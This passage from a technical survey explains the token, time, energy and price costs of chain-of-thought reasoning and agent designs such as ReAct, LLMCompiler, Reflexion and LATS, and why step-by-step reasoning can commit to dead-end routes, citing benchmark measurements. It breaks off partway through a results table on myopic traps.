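In the example, the chain has 80 times as many output tokens but takes only 3.4 times as long and costs 9.8 times as much. Both totals include a fixed part, which is the same with or without the chain. Let a be the number of output tokens that would take as long, or cost as much, as this fixed part. Going from m to n output tokens then multiplies the total by

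(a + n) / (a + m)

For latency, a is 2.27 × 69, or about 157 tokens. For price, a is only 40 tokens, because 200 input tokens cost as much as 40 output tokens. The chain adds proportionally less when the fixed part is larger.

A longer prompt can make the latency multiplier larger than the price multiplier. With 5,000 input tokens, a rises to 1,000 for price, and the chain makes the reply only 1.4 times as expensive. The latency multiplier would still be about 3.4 if the longer prompt hardly delayed the first token. At these rates, the two multipliers are equal for a prompt of about 780 tokens.

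In Reddi's own example of chain-of-thought costs, the price is at the opposite extreme, with no fixed part. The example compares eight reasoning steps of 50 tokens each with a one-step, 50-token answer, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on H100s. The eight steps cost 8 times as much to serve as the single step and take 6.5 times as long, about 17.9 seconds. These times imply an initial wait of about 0.6 seconds, followed by 43 milliseconds per token. The wait equals the time for about 14 tokens, so a is about 14 for latency, and (14 + 400) / (14 + 50) gives the ratio of about 6.5.

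The factor of 8 for cost counts only the tokens written. Reddi reasons that decoding takes most of the servers' time, so a company that answers 100 questions per second would need about eight times as many GPUs to use chains for all of them. Including the cost of reading the prompt would lower the factor a little. The comparison also starts from an answer of 50 tokens, so it is a poor guide to questions that a model could answer in one word. A more general formula in the same paper treats each step as a separate call and would give a factor of 8 for latency too.

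### What happens when reasoning is switched on

*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) measured the resources that reasoning uses when agents do routine office tasks, such as finding lines in text files, summarizing spreadsheets and querying databases. Five Qwen3 models did the tasks with reasoning off and on. The table gives averages per task, all measured on the same type of hardware.

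| Model | Accuracy | Output tokens | Ratio | Seconds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.8% → 50.5% | 905 → 12,995 | 14.4 | 55 → 299 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 49.1% → 62.5% | 632 → 6,663 | 10.5 | 39 → 150 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.7% → 69.1% | 449 → 4,930 | 11.0 | 21 → 118 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 61.6% → 67.6% | 468 → 4,735 | 10.1 | 30 → 163 | 5.4 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 58.1% → 72.7% | 448 → 5,217 | 11.6 | 31 → 212 | 6.8 |

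Roig sums this up as 10 to 14 times the output tokens and 4 to 6 times the time. Time grows less than tokens because it includes running the tools and reading files, which reasoning doesn't necessarily lengthen. If that part took the same time in both rows for the 14B model, the figures fit 11 seconds per task plus 22 milliseconds per token.

Roig considers the extra cost hard to justify for such tasks. In one comparison that supports this, a later version of Qwen3 30B-A3B, trained only to answer without long reasoning, scored 69.6% with 731 tokens in 46 seconds. It achieved most of the gain from reasoning in about a fifth of the time. The original models may simply have been weak with reasoning turned off, as *OptimalThinkingBench* also suggested.

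Kim and Huang (2026), in *FinRetrieval*, found much smaller increases. Their agents answered 500 questions by looking up single figures in a financial database.

| Model | Median seconds | Ratio | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9.9 → 31.2 | 3.2 | 9.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.6 → 25.0 | 1.3 | 4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.2 → 25.5 | 1.2 | 2.8 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.9 → 44.5 | 1.2 | 4.0 points |

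Token use rose by a factor of only 1.0 to 1.2, compared with 10 to 14 in Roig's test. Much of this difference arises because Roig counts only output tokens, while Kim and Huang also count input. Their medians of about 28,000 tokens per question for OpenAI's model and 75,000 for Anthropic's must be mostly input, since the answer is a single number. Adding 1,400 tokens of reasoning to a total of 28,000 raises it by only 5%.

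Including the input would shrink Roig's ratios as well. The agents in that study read about 30,000 tokens per task on average. If input cost a fifth as much as output, as it does for Fable, that would equal 6,000 output tokens. The 14B model's bill would then rise about 1.7 times rather than 11 times, assuming that it read an average amount and that reasoning didn't change the number of calls. (An agent rereads much of its context at every call, which is why the input is so large.)

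The reasoning settings differed too. Kim and Huang limited Claude to 8,000 tokens of reasoning, while the smallest Qwen model wrote an average of 13,000 tokens per task. Gemini's reasoning can't be turned off completely, so its ratio of 1.2 compares high reasoning with low reasoning. GPT-5.2 took the least time without reasoning, and reasoning added 21 seconds, compared with 4 to 8 for the other models. Both differences raise its ratio. Kim and Huang attribute GPT-5.2's larger gain in accuracy to its weaker use of the database when reasoning was off.

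### Writing fewer tokens

The most direct way to make a chain cheaper is to shorten its steps. In Chain of Draft, a method from Xu and colleagues, the prompt tells the model to think step by step but keep each step to five words at most, and includes a few worked examples in that style. In one problem, Jason had 20 lollipops, gave some away and now has 12. An ordinary chain takes six numbered steps to explain the subtraction. The short version is "20 - x = 12; x = 20 - 12 = 8." It keeps the intermediate results and drops most of the sentences around them.

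Xu and colleagues compared three prompts on GSM8K:

| Model | Prompt | Accuracy | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Direct answer | 53.3% | 1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | Chain of Draft | 91.1% | 44 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | Full chain | 95.4% | 205 | 4.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Direct answer | 64.6% | 1 | 0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chain of Draft | 91.4% | 40 | 1.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Full chain | 95.8% | 190 | 3.1 |

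The short chains used about 80% fewer tokens and kept most of the gain over direct answers, but they raised the share of wrong answers from under 5% to about 9%. They did not reduce accuracy on easier tasks. Both models tracked a series of coin flips perfectly with either kind of chain, and on questions about sports, the short chains raised Claude's accuracy from 93.2% to 97.3% while cutting its average reply from 189 tokens to 14.

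The short steps needed worked examples to be effective. Without them, Claude's accuracy on GSM8K was 65.5% with short steps, barely above the 61.9% for direct answers and well below the 90.4% for a full chain. Even with examples, models with 3 billion parameters or fewer lost more accuracy than larger ones. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, fell from 70.7% to 52.5%. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have seen few such terse solutions in training. *Efficient Reasoning via Chain of Unconscious Thought* (2025) objects that a five-word limit doesn't suit every task and that a model may write more steps to make up for shorter ones. The large savings on GSM8K suggest that models didn't add many steps there.

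Another option is to limit the length of the whole chain. Xu and colleagues describe two earlier methods that put a token budget in the prompt. Models often write far more than the budget allows when it is unrealistically small, so one of the methods first has the model estimate a suitable budget for each problem. This requires an extra call, and the estimate can be wrong.

Reasoning models now usually come with effort settings. On its *Anthropic* page for November 2026, Artificial Analysis compares the five settings of Fable 5.2 using its own Intelligence Index, a set of tests that includes many agent tasks.

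| Effort | Score | Cost per task | Minutes per task | Seconds until the answer begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54 | $3.10 | 5.5 | 7 |
| Medium | 56 | $3.80 | 6.5 | 10 |
| High | 62 | $9.08 | 15.1 | 22 |
| Extra high | 62 | $14.83 | 24.4 | 51 |
| Maximum | 65 | $26.54 | 41.8 | 245 |

Raising effort from low to maximum adds 11 points but costs more than eight times as much. The step from medium to high adds 6 points, while the next step adds nothing to the rounded score and costs over 60% more. Fable 5.1 scored a point lower at maximum effort than at extra high.

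An effort setting applies to easy and hard questions alike, although the model may still adjust how much it writes. *DART* (2026) describes a method that decides for each question whether the model should reason at length. The model first writes short drafts without reasoning. If they agree, it accepts their answer, and otherwise it reasons at length. With Qwen3-8B on a set of 500 mathematics problems, the method averaged 3,475 tokens and 29.5 seconds, compared with 5,382 tokens and 67.6 seconds for a baseline that reasoned at length more often. Accuracy was 2.6 points higher. The drafts can agree on a wrong answer, so the method sometimes accepts an error that longer reasoning might have corrected.

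### Writing the same chain faster

Speculative decoding generates a chain faster without making it shorter. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass, much as it processes a prompt during prefill. The large model keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects and replaces that one. The small model then continues from there. If the large model accepts three tokens and replaces the fourth, one read of its weights has produced four tokens instead of one. The rule for accepting tokens can preserve the large model's probabilities, so accuracy doesn't suffer. The speedup depends on how often the large model accepts the drafted tokens.

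In a riskier version, described in *Efficient Reasoning for LLMs through Speculative Chain-of-Thought* (2025), a small model writes five complete chains in parallel. The large model selects one or, on harder problems, does more of the reasoning itself. The large model wrote between 2.8% and 45.9% of the reasoning tokens, depending on the models and the task. Accuracy stayed close to that of the large model alone, but this method can change it because the final answer may rest on reasoning that the large model would not have written.

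Anthropic also offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that generates output up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token.

Adding machines helps a single chain much less than it helps several independent ones. Ten independent chains can run on ten machines in the time the longest one takes. Ten machines can't split a single chain of the same total length this way, because each machine would have to wait for the previous one's text.

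Several GPUs can share the work on each token, as the two H100s do in Reddi's example, but they have to exchange results at every layer. Reading weights takes only 21 of the estimated 43 milliseconds per token. Four GPUs would halve that time, saving about 10 milliseconds, so the chain would finish at most a quarter sooner on twice the hardware. The extra communication would reduce that gain.

A model can generate parts of a reply in parallel if they don't depend on each other. Xu and colleagues mention Skeleton-of-Thought, in which the model first writes an outline and then expands all the points at the same time. This reduces the wait but not the total computation, and it doesn't work for a calculation in which each line uses the result of the previous one.

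## Chains inside an agent's loop of thought, action and observation

A chain of thought in a single reply can use only what the prompt contains and what the model learned in training. An agent's chain runs over many model calls, and the results of its actions, such as web searches, are added to the context between calls. The best-known design for such a chain is ReAct (2022), named for "reasoning" and "acting", which coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex still follow.

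### One question in five steps

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) gave the largest PaLM model three tools for using Wikipedia. "Search" returns the first five sentences of a page, or a list of similar titles if the page doesn't exist. "Lookup" finds the next sentence on the page that contains a given phrase, and "finish" submits an answer. The prompt contained six complete runs that the researchers had written by hand. One run answers a question about the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny (an episode of mountain building) extends into. Researchers call such questions multi-hop because the answer to one part determines where to look for the next.

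| Step | Thought | Tool call | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orogeny, then the area, then its elevation | Search "Colorado orogeny" | A period of mountain building in and around Colorado |
| 2 | This doesn't mention the eastern sector | Look up "eastern sector" | It extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | Find the elevation of the High Plains | Search "High Plains" | The name can mean two different regions |
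| 4 | It must be the one in the United States | Search "High Plains (United States)" | The land rises from about 1,800 to 7,000 feet |
| 5 | That is the answer | Finish with "1,800 to 7,000 ft" | |

At each step, the model writes a thought and a tool call and then stops. The program runs the tool, puts the observation at the end of the text and calls the model again with everything so far. If zₜ is the thought at step t, aₜ the action and oₜ the observation, the model samples each step from

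p(zₜ, aₜ | x, z₁, a₁, o₁ … zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

This is the formula for an ordinary chain with the observations added. The run is still a single chain, because every step has one continuation and depends on all the steps before it. When the search in step 3 led to a page that didn't help, the agent added a fourth step instead of returning to step 2 to try something else, and the page stayed in the context.

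Unlike the steps in an ordinary chain, the observations come from outside the model, so they can contradict its reasoning. If the model misremembered where the eastern sector lies, it would carry the mistake through an ordinary chain, but here the second observation gives it the right location.

Access to outside information made ReAct more accurate on one task but not another. On FEVER, where the task is to check claims against Wikipedia, ReAct scored 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for an ordinary chain of thought. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, it scored 27.4% and the ordinary chain scored 29.4%. Yao, Zhao and colleagues read 200 of the HotpotQA runs and found that invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the ordinary chain's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of the ordinary chain's, and in some of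 these the model kept repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

The thoughts helped the agent choose actions. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, the agent completed 71% of the tasks with the best ReAct prompt and 45% with the best prompt without thoughts. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the usual explanation and attributes the performance on ALFWorld to worked examples that closely resemble the test tasks. It reports that changes as small as using synonyms in the examples could disrupt that performance. However, both prompts in the original comparison used the same example runs, so resemblance alone doesn't explain the gap.

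Reasoning models now write thoughts before each action without needing examples, and this can make a run shorter. In *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code with two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6. On a set of data-analysis tasks, Gemma averaged 18 turns (rounds of tool calls and results) per task with reasoning on and 109 with it off. Much of the difference came from the file-editing tool. Without reasoning, Gemma tried to edit files 2,757 times and failed in 95% of the attempts, often retrying an edit that had just failed. The difference was much smaller for Qwen.

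### Writing the plan first

An agent can also write the whole plan first and then carry it out, instead of deciding each step after seeing the last result. This takes fewer model calls, but the agent has to plan without seeing anything the tools return. For the Colorado question, the plan could include "search for the area found in step 2" without naming the High Plains. It probably wouldn't allow for a name with two meanings, so the agent would get stuck on the result of step 3.

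Plans have another advantage, which is that they can show which steps don't depend on each other. LLMCompiler, a system that Kim, Moon and colleagues (2024) describe in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*, uses this to run several tools at once. Their example asks how much Microsoft's market value would have to grow to exceed Apple's. The system has three parts:

- The planner, a language model, writes a list of tasks. Task 1 searches for Microsoft's market value, task 2 searches for Apple's, and task 3 does the calculation. Since the planner doesn't know the two values yet, it writes the placeholders `$1` and `$2` in task 3.
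- The task fetching unit, an ordinary program, treats each placeholder as an edge in a dependency graph. Tasks 1 and 2 have no placeholders, so it releases both immediately. When their results arrive, it puts them into task 3 and releases that too.
- The executor runs every released task at the same time as the others.

A model then writes the answer from the results. If each search took two seconds and the calculation one, the tools would take five seconds in sequence but three with the searches run in parallel. In general, the tool time falls from the sum of all the task times to the time along the longest path through the graph. The planner sends out each task as soon as that task is written, so the first search can start before the plan is complete.

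Kim, Moon and colleagues compared LLMCompiler with ReAct, using versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each cell gives ReAct's figure first, then LLMCompiler's.

| Task | Accuracy | Seconds | Cost per 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing two things (HotpotQA) | 62.5% → 62.0% | 7.1 → 4.0 | $5.00 → $1.47 |
| Finding a similar film | 72.5% → 77.1% | 20.5 → 5.5 | $20.46 → $3.04 |
| Calculations with looked-up facts | 89.1% → 89.4% | 35.9 → 16.7 | $480 → $103 |

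The time saving is largest on the film task because it allows eight independent searches. The cost is lower than ReAct's mainly because ReAct calls the model after every tool result and resends the history each time. On the first two tasks, ReAct had extra instructions not to repeat calls or stop early, so its most familiar faults explain less of the difference there.

These tasks suit the method. The HotpotQA questions all compared two things, which a system can look up separately. In the Colorado question, by contrast, each search depends on the previous result, so the dependency graph is a chain and nothing can run in parallel.

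LLMCompiler can also replan by sending the results back to the planner, which writes a new graph. Kim, Moon and colleagues used this for the Game of 24, where the system can't plan the second round of calculations until it has chosen the best results of the first. An agent that replanned after every task would be deciding step by step, much like ReAct.

Whether a plan helps also depends on what the tools do. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, Kim, Moon and colleagues gave LLMCompiler a tool that opens all the products in a list of search results, typically ten. With GPT-3.5, LLMCompiler bought a fully suitable product 48% of the time and took 10.5 seconds, while ReAct succeeded 20% of the time and took 6 seconds. Another group later found LLMCompiler less efficient than ReAct on the same shop. In their tests, each search or click depended heavily on the one before, and planning ahead led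 to unnecessary tool calls.

### What resending the history costs

A model has no memory between calls, so the agent program sends the whole history every time. Let B be the number of tokens in the base prompt, which includes the instructions, the tool descriptions and the question. Let s be the number of tokens that each step adds, counting the thought, the tool call and the observation. Call number i then reads B + (i − 1)s tokens, and n calls read

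nB + s·n(n − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, because the model rereads each added token in every later call. With a base prompt of 3,000 tokens and 500 tokens per step, the second term is larger than the first after 13 calls. Over 50 calls, the model reads 762,500 tokens, although the last call's input is only 27,500 tokens.

Most of this reading repeats work the server has already done. With prefix caching, the server keeps its intermediate results for a text. When a later call begins with exactly the same tokens, the server loads those results and processes only the tokens that follow. This suits ReAct's history, which only grows at the end. According to *The Harness Effect* (2026), providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal input rate for cached tokens. The table applies this to the example.

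| Calls | Input tokens | New tokens | Price with caching, as full-price tokens | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52,500 | 7,500 | 12,000 | 77% |
| 50 | 762,500 | 27,500 | 101,000 | 87% |
| 100 | 2,775,000 | 52,500 | 324,750 | 88% |

At $8 per million input tokens, for example, the input for 50 calls would cost $6.10 without caching and 81 cents with it. The real saving may be slightly smaller. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) notes that the bill for Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a separate charge for adding new tokens to the cache. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) accounts for such a charge and concludes that caching reduces the quadratic part of the cost but increases the linear part, so it saves money in long runs.

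Caching therefore lowers the cost of a growing history but doesn't stop the growth. For that, the agent program has to shorten the history, for example by summarizing old steps or storing long tool results elsewhere. But any change near the beginning of the text prevents the server from reusing the cache for what follows. In *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), reuse fell to 1% or less in agents that often rearranged their context. Passing the history to a cheaper model also prevents reuse, since the new model has nothing in its cache.

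Kumar and Pandey (2026), in *TurnCost*, recalculated the cost of 600 published runs by coding agents, assuming almost perfect caching. The median run had between 60 and 134 turns, depending on the model and the agent program. The cache supplied 98.6% of the input tokens, and charging the full rate for them would have overstated the cost about sevenfold. The number of turns accounted for 84% of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), and the average length of tool results for only 4%. Part of this is true by definition, because more turns mean more calls to pay for. But shortening the tool results, as many cost-cutting methods do, could save little when the median result had fewer than 300 tokens. Kumar and Pandey did not test whether agents could take fewer turns and still succeed.

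An agent's history adds less to the running time than to the number of tokens. In the runs by Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, the model accounted for 71% to 98% of the total time and the tools for the rest. The model spent between 91% and 98.6% of its time on decode, the phase in which it writes. These runs had enough memory to keep every agent's history in the cache. When the researchers raised the number of agents on one server from 15 to 20, the histories no longer fitted in the cache, and the share of tokens read from it dropped from 99% to 17%. Each agent then wrote 17 tokens per second instead of 30.

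### Five designs on the same tasks

Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, measured how much time and energy different agent designs use. They compared ordinary chain of thought, ReAct, LLMCompiler and two designs that make more than one attempt at a task, Reflexion and LATS. Reflexion runs a ReAct loop, has the model criticize the attempt, then tries again with the criticism in the context. LATS searches a tree of possible steps. The tasks were HotpotQA, WebShop, mathematics problems and short programming problems, though not every design suited every task. The researchers measured accuracy on 50 questions per setting. They ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on one A100 GPU and the 70-billion-parameter version on eight, with prefix caching on by default.

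The ordinary chain made one model call per question. The designs with tools averaged 9.2 times as many, and LATS made 71. Model calls took 69.4% of the total time and tools 30.2%, but the share varied with the tool. A call to Wikipedia took 1.2 seconds on average, while a page of the simulated shop, which ran locally, took as little as 0.02 seconds. Model calls and tool calls rarely overlapped, because the model's output determines which tool to run, and the model usually needs the tool's result to continue. Even in LLMCompiler, which is designed to overlap them, they overlapped only 18.2% of the time. On tasks with slow outside tools, the GPU was idle for up to 54.5% of a run.

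Prefix caching reduced the time spent reading input by 60.1% but the total time for model calls by only 15.7%, again because the model spends most of that time writing output. Caching helped much more on a busy server, where one agent's long input can delay everyone else's output. It let the server handle 5.6 times as many ReAct requests.

For Reflexion and LATS, Kim, Shin and colleagues reported the most accurate settings on HotpotQA:

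| Model | Design | Accuracy | Seconds | Energy per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reflexion | 38% | 649 | 41.5 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 8B | LATS | 80% | 381 | 22.8 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Reflexion | 67% | 720 | 348.4 Wh |
| Llama 3.1 70B | LATS | 82% | 306 | 158.5 Wh |

LATS was more accurate than Reflexion with both models and took about half the time, even though it explores many more alternatives. It is faster because it can try several next steps from the same point at once, which together take about as long as the slowest one. Reflexion has to finish and criticize its first attempt before beginning a second, so the times add up. Running steps together also uses the GPU better, since one read of the model's weights produces a token for every branch. The branches share the same history, so the server can store it once, which cut LATS's memory use by 64.8%.

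Trying more alternative steps at each point can also shorten the search. When Kim, Shin and colleagues raised the number of alternatives from 1 to 16, accuracy rose by 14.4 percentage points and the average time fell by 196 seconds, because the search found a good answer in fewer rounds. Reflexion's returns diminished sharply with further attempts. An early gain of 4 points took less than 9 extra seconds, while a later gain of the same size took another 270.

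The speed of LATS depends on its implementation. The original ran model calls one after another, and Kim, Shin and colleagues rewrote it to run them in parallel. In the earlier WebShop test by Kim, Moon and colleagues, LATS took 1,066 seconds per task.

Both designs are also far slower than a single loop. One ReAct run on HotpotQA averaged 9.6 seconds with the small model, about a fortieth of the time LATS took. A branching agent can finish sooner than one that keeps retrying, but this comparison doesn't show that it can finish sooner than a single chain.

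The test has other limits. Both models date from 2024. With 50 questions, the 42-point gap between the two designs on the small model is too large to be chance, but the 15-point gap on the large model has a margin of error of about 17 points. The time and energy figures were measured with one request running at a time, so LATS's branches had full use of the hardware. On a busy server they would compete with other users' requests, and the researchers warn that the many simultaneous calls put pressure on memory.

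Results with newer models suggest that the benefit of search depends heavily on the task. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 completed 44% of ALFWorld tasks with a plain ReAct loop and 92% with search. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, it solved 38% with the plain loop and 40% with search.

Reflexion also did better with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, found that it raised accuracy on HotpotQA from ReAct's 38.3% to 46.0%, and on FEVER from 62.2% to 78.4%, but used about five times as many tokens on both. These results overstate how well Reflexion would do in ordinary use, where an agent has no true answer to check against. The test program compared every attempt with the true answer and stopped as soon as one was right.

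### Step by step or plan first: measurements from 2026

*Energy-Aware Agentic Orchestration for Multi-Site Service Deployment* (Moreira, Chaves and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of energy use. The agent in the study managed software in two data centers, one in Portugal and one in Spain. It used a small Qwen model with 7 billion parameters and handled ten requests five times each. A simple request asked for a site's current power use, and a complex one asked why power use had jumped in the last five minutes. Each table cell shows the value for ReAct first, then the value for the plan-first agent.

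| Requests | Model calls | Seconds | GPU energy in joules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 2.0 → 2.0 | 6.6 → 6.8 | 395 → 449 |
| Medium | 3.1 → 2.5 | 20.9 → 19.9 | 1,532 → 1,450 |
| Complex | 5.3 → 3.0 | 36.8 → 16.3 | 3,277 → 1,476 |

Planning first saved almost no time or energy until requests were complex enough that ReAct needed more than five calls. It then cut both by more than half. Prefix caching, which had reduced ReAct's average energy use by 29.4%, was on for these measurements. Time and energy usually rise together on the same hardware. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (Astekin, Tun and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of 0.987 between them, on logarithmic scales, across five kinds of software task.

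Moreira and colleagues checked whether the agents made executable tool calls, which both always did, but not whether their decisions were good. The plan-first agent averaged 4.3 tool calls and ReAct 5.8, so the saving on complex requests could come partly from a less thorough investigation.

*MobilityBench* (2026), a test of route planning, suggests that this concern is justified. ReAct used about 35% more input tokens than a plan-first agent but generally completed more tasks correctly. The plan-first agent did best on structured tasks with a logical order.

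Speed comparisons can also mix the effect of planning with the effects of other changes. *KAIJU* (2026) describes a system that, like LLMCompiler, runs a dependency graph. The system took 9.5 seconds on complex questions, compared with 28.9 for ReAct, and 25.2 seconds on questions that needed calculations, compared with 43.7 for ReAct. It ran independent tasks in parallel and kept each call's context short, but it also gave some of the later work to a smaller, faster model, which its ReAct version couldn't do.

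An agent can combine the two approaches by writing a plan, checking it and working through it step by step. This takes more tokens and time than ReAct alone, because the agent plans in addition to running the full loop. In *Prefix Executability* (2026), which used airline and retail tasks, a checked plan increased token use by about 14% and time by 46% with GPT-5.4, and by 7% and 8% with Llama 4 Maverick.

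## How a chain commits to one route and loses the others

A chain of thought or an agent's run can fail in two ways. In a slip, the model does a step wrongly, such as writing 13 − 9 = 5. In a commitment error, every step is valid but the chosen route can't reach the answer. In the Game of 24, for example, 4 + 4 = 8 is correct, but if the remaining numbers are then 8 and 10, no operation on them gives 24. More careful arithmetic would prevent slips but not commitment errors.

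### Slips over many steps

Suppose each step is right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single wrong step ruins the result. A chain of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 99% accuracy per step, a 100-step chain succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37).

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve this formula for the number of steps a model can complete with a success rate of s, which is ln s / ln p. For a success rate of 50%, this is 69 steps at 99% per-step accuracy, 693 at 99.9% and about 6,900 at 99.99%. Small gains in per-step accuracy can therefore make much longer tasks possible.

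Real errors are unlikely to be independent, if only because some problems are harder than others. If half of all tasks have a step accuracy of 98% and the other half 100%, the average is still 99%, but 57% of 100-step chains succeed instead of 37%. When errors cluster in some runs, more of the other runs are error-free. *World Model Science* (2026) found such clustering in agents, whose errors were correlated over time and came in cascades. The largest cascade grew from 7 to 490 as the tasks got longer. The formula also leaves out corrections, which reasoning models often attempt.

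Sinha and colleagues tested execution separately from planning. They gave models a list of words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up that word's number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right. But within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3-32B answering without reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. If its accuracy were the same on every turn, that would mean about 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy at the start.

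To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 dropped as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model that predicts likely text tends to continue a history full of mistakes with another mistake. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse after a faulty one.

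Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to imitate the history. The test program also removed the models' earlier reasoning from the context, and they worked out each new turn without referring to previous answers. Removing old turns also helped the models without reasoning.

When the models had to add up many numbers in one turn, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one uncorrected slip per 10,000 steps. The task was artificial and the models were from 2025, but slips in simple calculations were clearly becoming rare. The task supplied the plan, so the models didn't have to choose between routes.

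### Two routes, one of them hopeless

In a simple example, a model takes route A with probability 0.9 and route B with probability 0.1. Route A never leads to a correct answer, while route B leads to one 90% of the time.

| Method | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Always take the likeliest step | 0 |
| Sample one chain | 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% |
| Sample ten independent chains | 1 − 0.91¹⁰ ≈ 61% that at least one is correct |
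| Open both routes and let an evaluator choose | 0.9 × the chance that it picks B |

The 61% is a success rate only if there is a way to identify the correct answer. On average, nine of the ten chains take route A, and if they all reach the same wrong answer, a majority vote returns it.

With both routes open, the success rate depends on how often the evaluator picks B. Choosing at random would give 45%, five times the success rate of a single chain. An evaluator that picked B a tenth of the time, as the model does, would give 9%, so branching would gain nothing. To match the 61%, the evaluator would have to pick B about 68% of the time.

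Making the model more accurate within each route barely helps. If B always succeeded, a single chain's success rate would rise from 9% to 10%. Temperature has a larger effect. If one token decides the route and the odds are 9 to 1 against B at a temperature of 1, they become 81 to 1 at 0.5, where a single chain succeeds 1.1% of the time, and 3 to 1 at 2, where it succeeds 22.5% of the time, ignoring the extra slips that a high temperature would cause.

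*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a real case with similar odds. Researchers asked an open model whether to walk or drive somewhere, when the right answer was to drive. In 210 runs, the model chose walking 194 times, driving 10 times and neither 6 times. Greedy decoding gave the wrong answer under all ten combinations of prompt and reasoning setting. Nine of the ten correct answers came with reasoning on, but at least 85% of the sampled runs in that mode were still wrong. The model never chose correctly when the required answer format put the action early. These results come from a single question, so they show that such odds occur but not how often.

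### Why step-wise scores can fail

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that step-by-step reasoning is inherently prone to this failure. In their model, an agent in state s takes an action a, and a fixed rule T(s, a) determines the next state. Each move earns a reward, and the return is the sum of the rewards over H moves. The agent gives each action a step-wise score û(s, a) for how good it looks at that moment, and always takes the highest-scoring one. Wang and colleagues treat ordinary chain of thought as a policy of this type.

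A policy that takes the highest-scoring action at each step can provably be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the score rates action a above action b, and neither earns an immediate reward. After a, the next move also earns nothing, while after b it earns M. The agent takes a and ends with zero, however large M is.

Beam search keeps several partial routes at once, and after each move it drops all but the B routes with the highest total scores. In the proof for beam search, B + 1 useless actions each score 1 and the one good action scores 0, so useless routes fill the beam and the good route is dropped after the first move. For a beam of eight routes, nine useless actions are enough. A wider beam can keep a low-scoring route for longer, but it ranks routes by the same scores, so for any width there is a case in which it loses the best one.

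Looking one move further solves the original problem. The agent tries both actions, finds a reward of 0 after a and M after b, and takes b. But a fixed lookahead can fail in the same way if the reward comes later. Wang and colleagues show that an agent that looks k moves ahead can miss ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋ rewards, where H is the total number of moves and the brackets mean rounding down. With 13 moves and a lookahead of three, it can miss three rewards and finish with no reward.

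These are all worst-case results, proved using environments constructed to make the score fail. Wang and colleagues do not assume that the score contains information about later rewards. If the score equaled the best return still available after each action, always choosing the highest-scoring action would be optimal. A language model's preferences probably fall between these two extremes, because the model has learned from complete solutions in which some first steps lead to good endings more often than others.

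A chain of thought can also include lookahead. Before choosing 4 + 4, a language model can write out which numbers would be left and notice the dead end. The formal model therefore fits an agent that acts after a brief thought better than one that reasons at length before its first action. Lookahead in text is less reliable than lookahead in the proof, though, because the language model has to predict the consequences instead of getting them from the true rule.

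### How often real models get trapped

Wang and colleagues tested agents that answer questions by following links through a database of facts, called a knowledge graph. The part of the graph each agent could search always contained a path to the answer. The researchers looked for "myopic traps", first moves with a high step-wise score that made the answer unreachable or much farther away than another move would have. They compared four methods:

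- **Single step** takes the move with the highest score.
- **Beam search** keeps eight routes.
- **Lookahead** tries out each move to a depth of two steps.
- **FLARE**, the researchers' own method, runs 16 trials of up to three steps, has a language model compare the resulting routes, and uses the results to rate the first moves. It makes one move and then plans again.

The table averages the results over three sets of questions. Accuracy is also averaged over four models and two agent programs.

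| Method | Took a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovered after an error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 71.5% |
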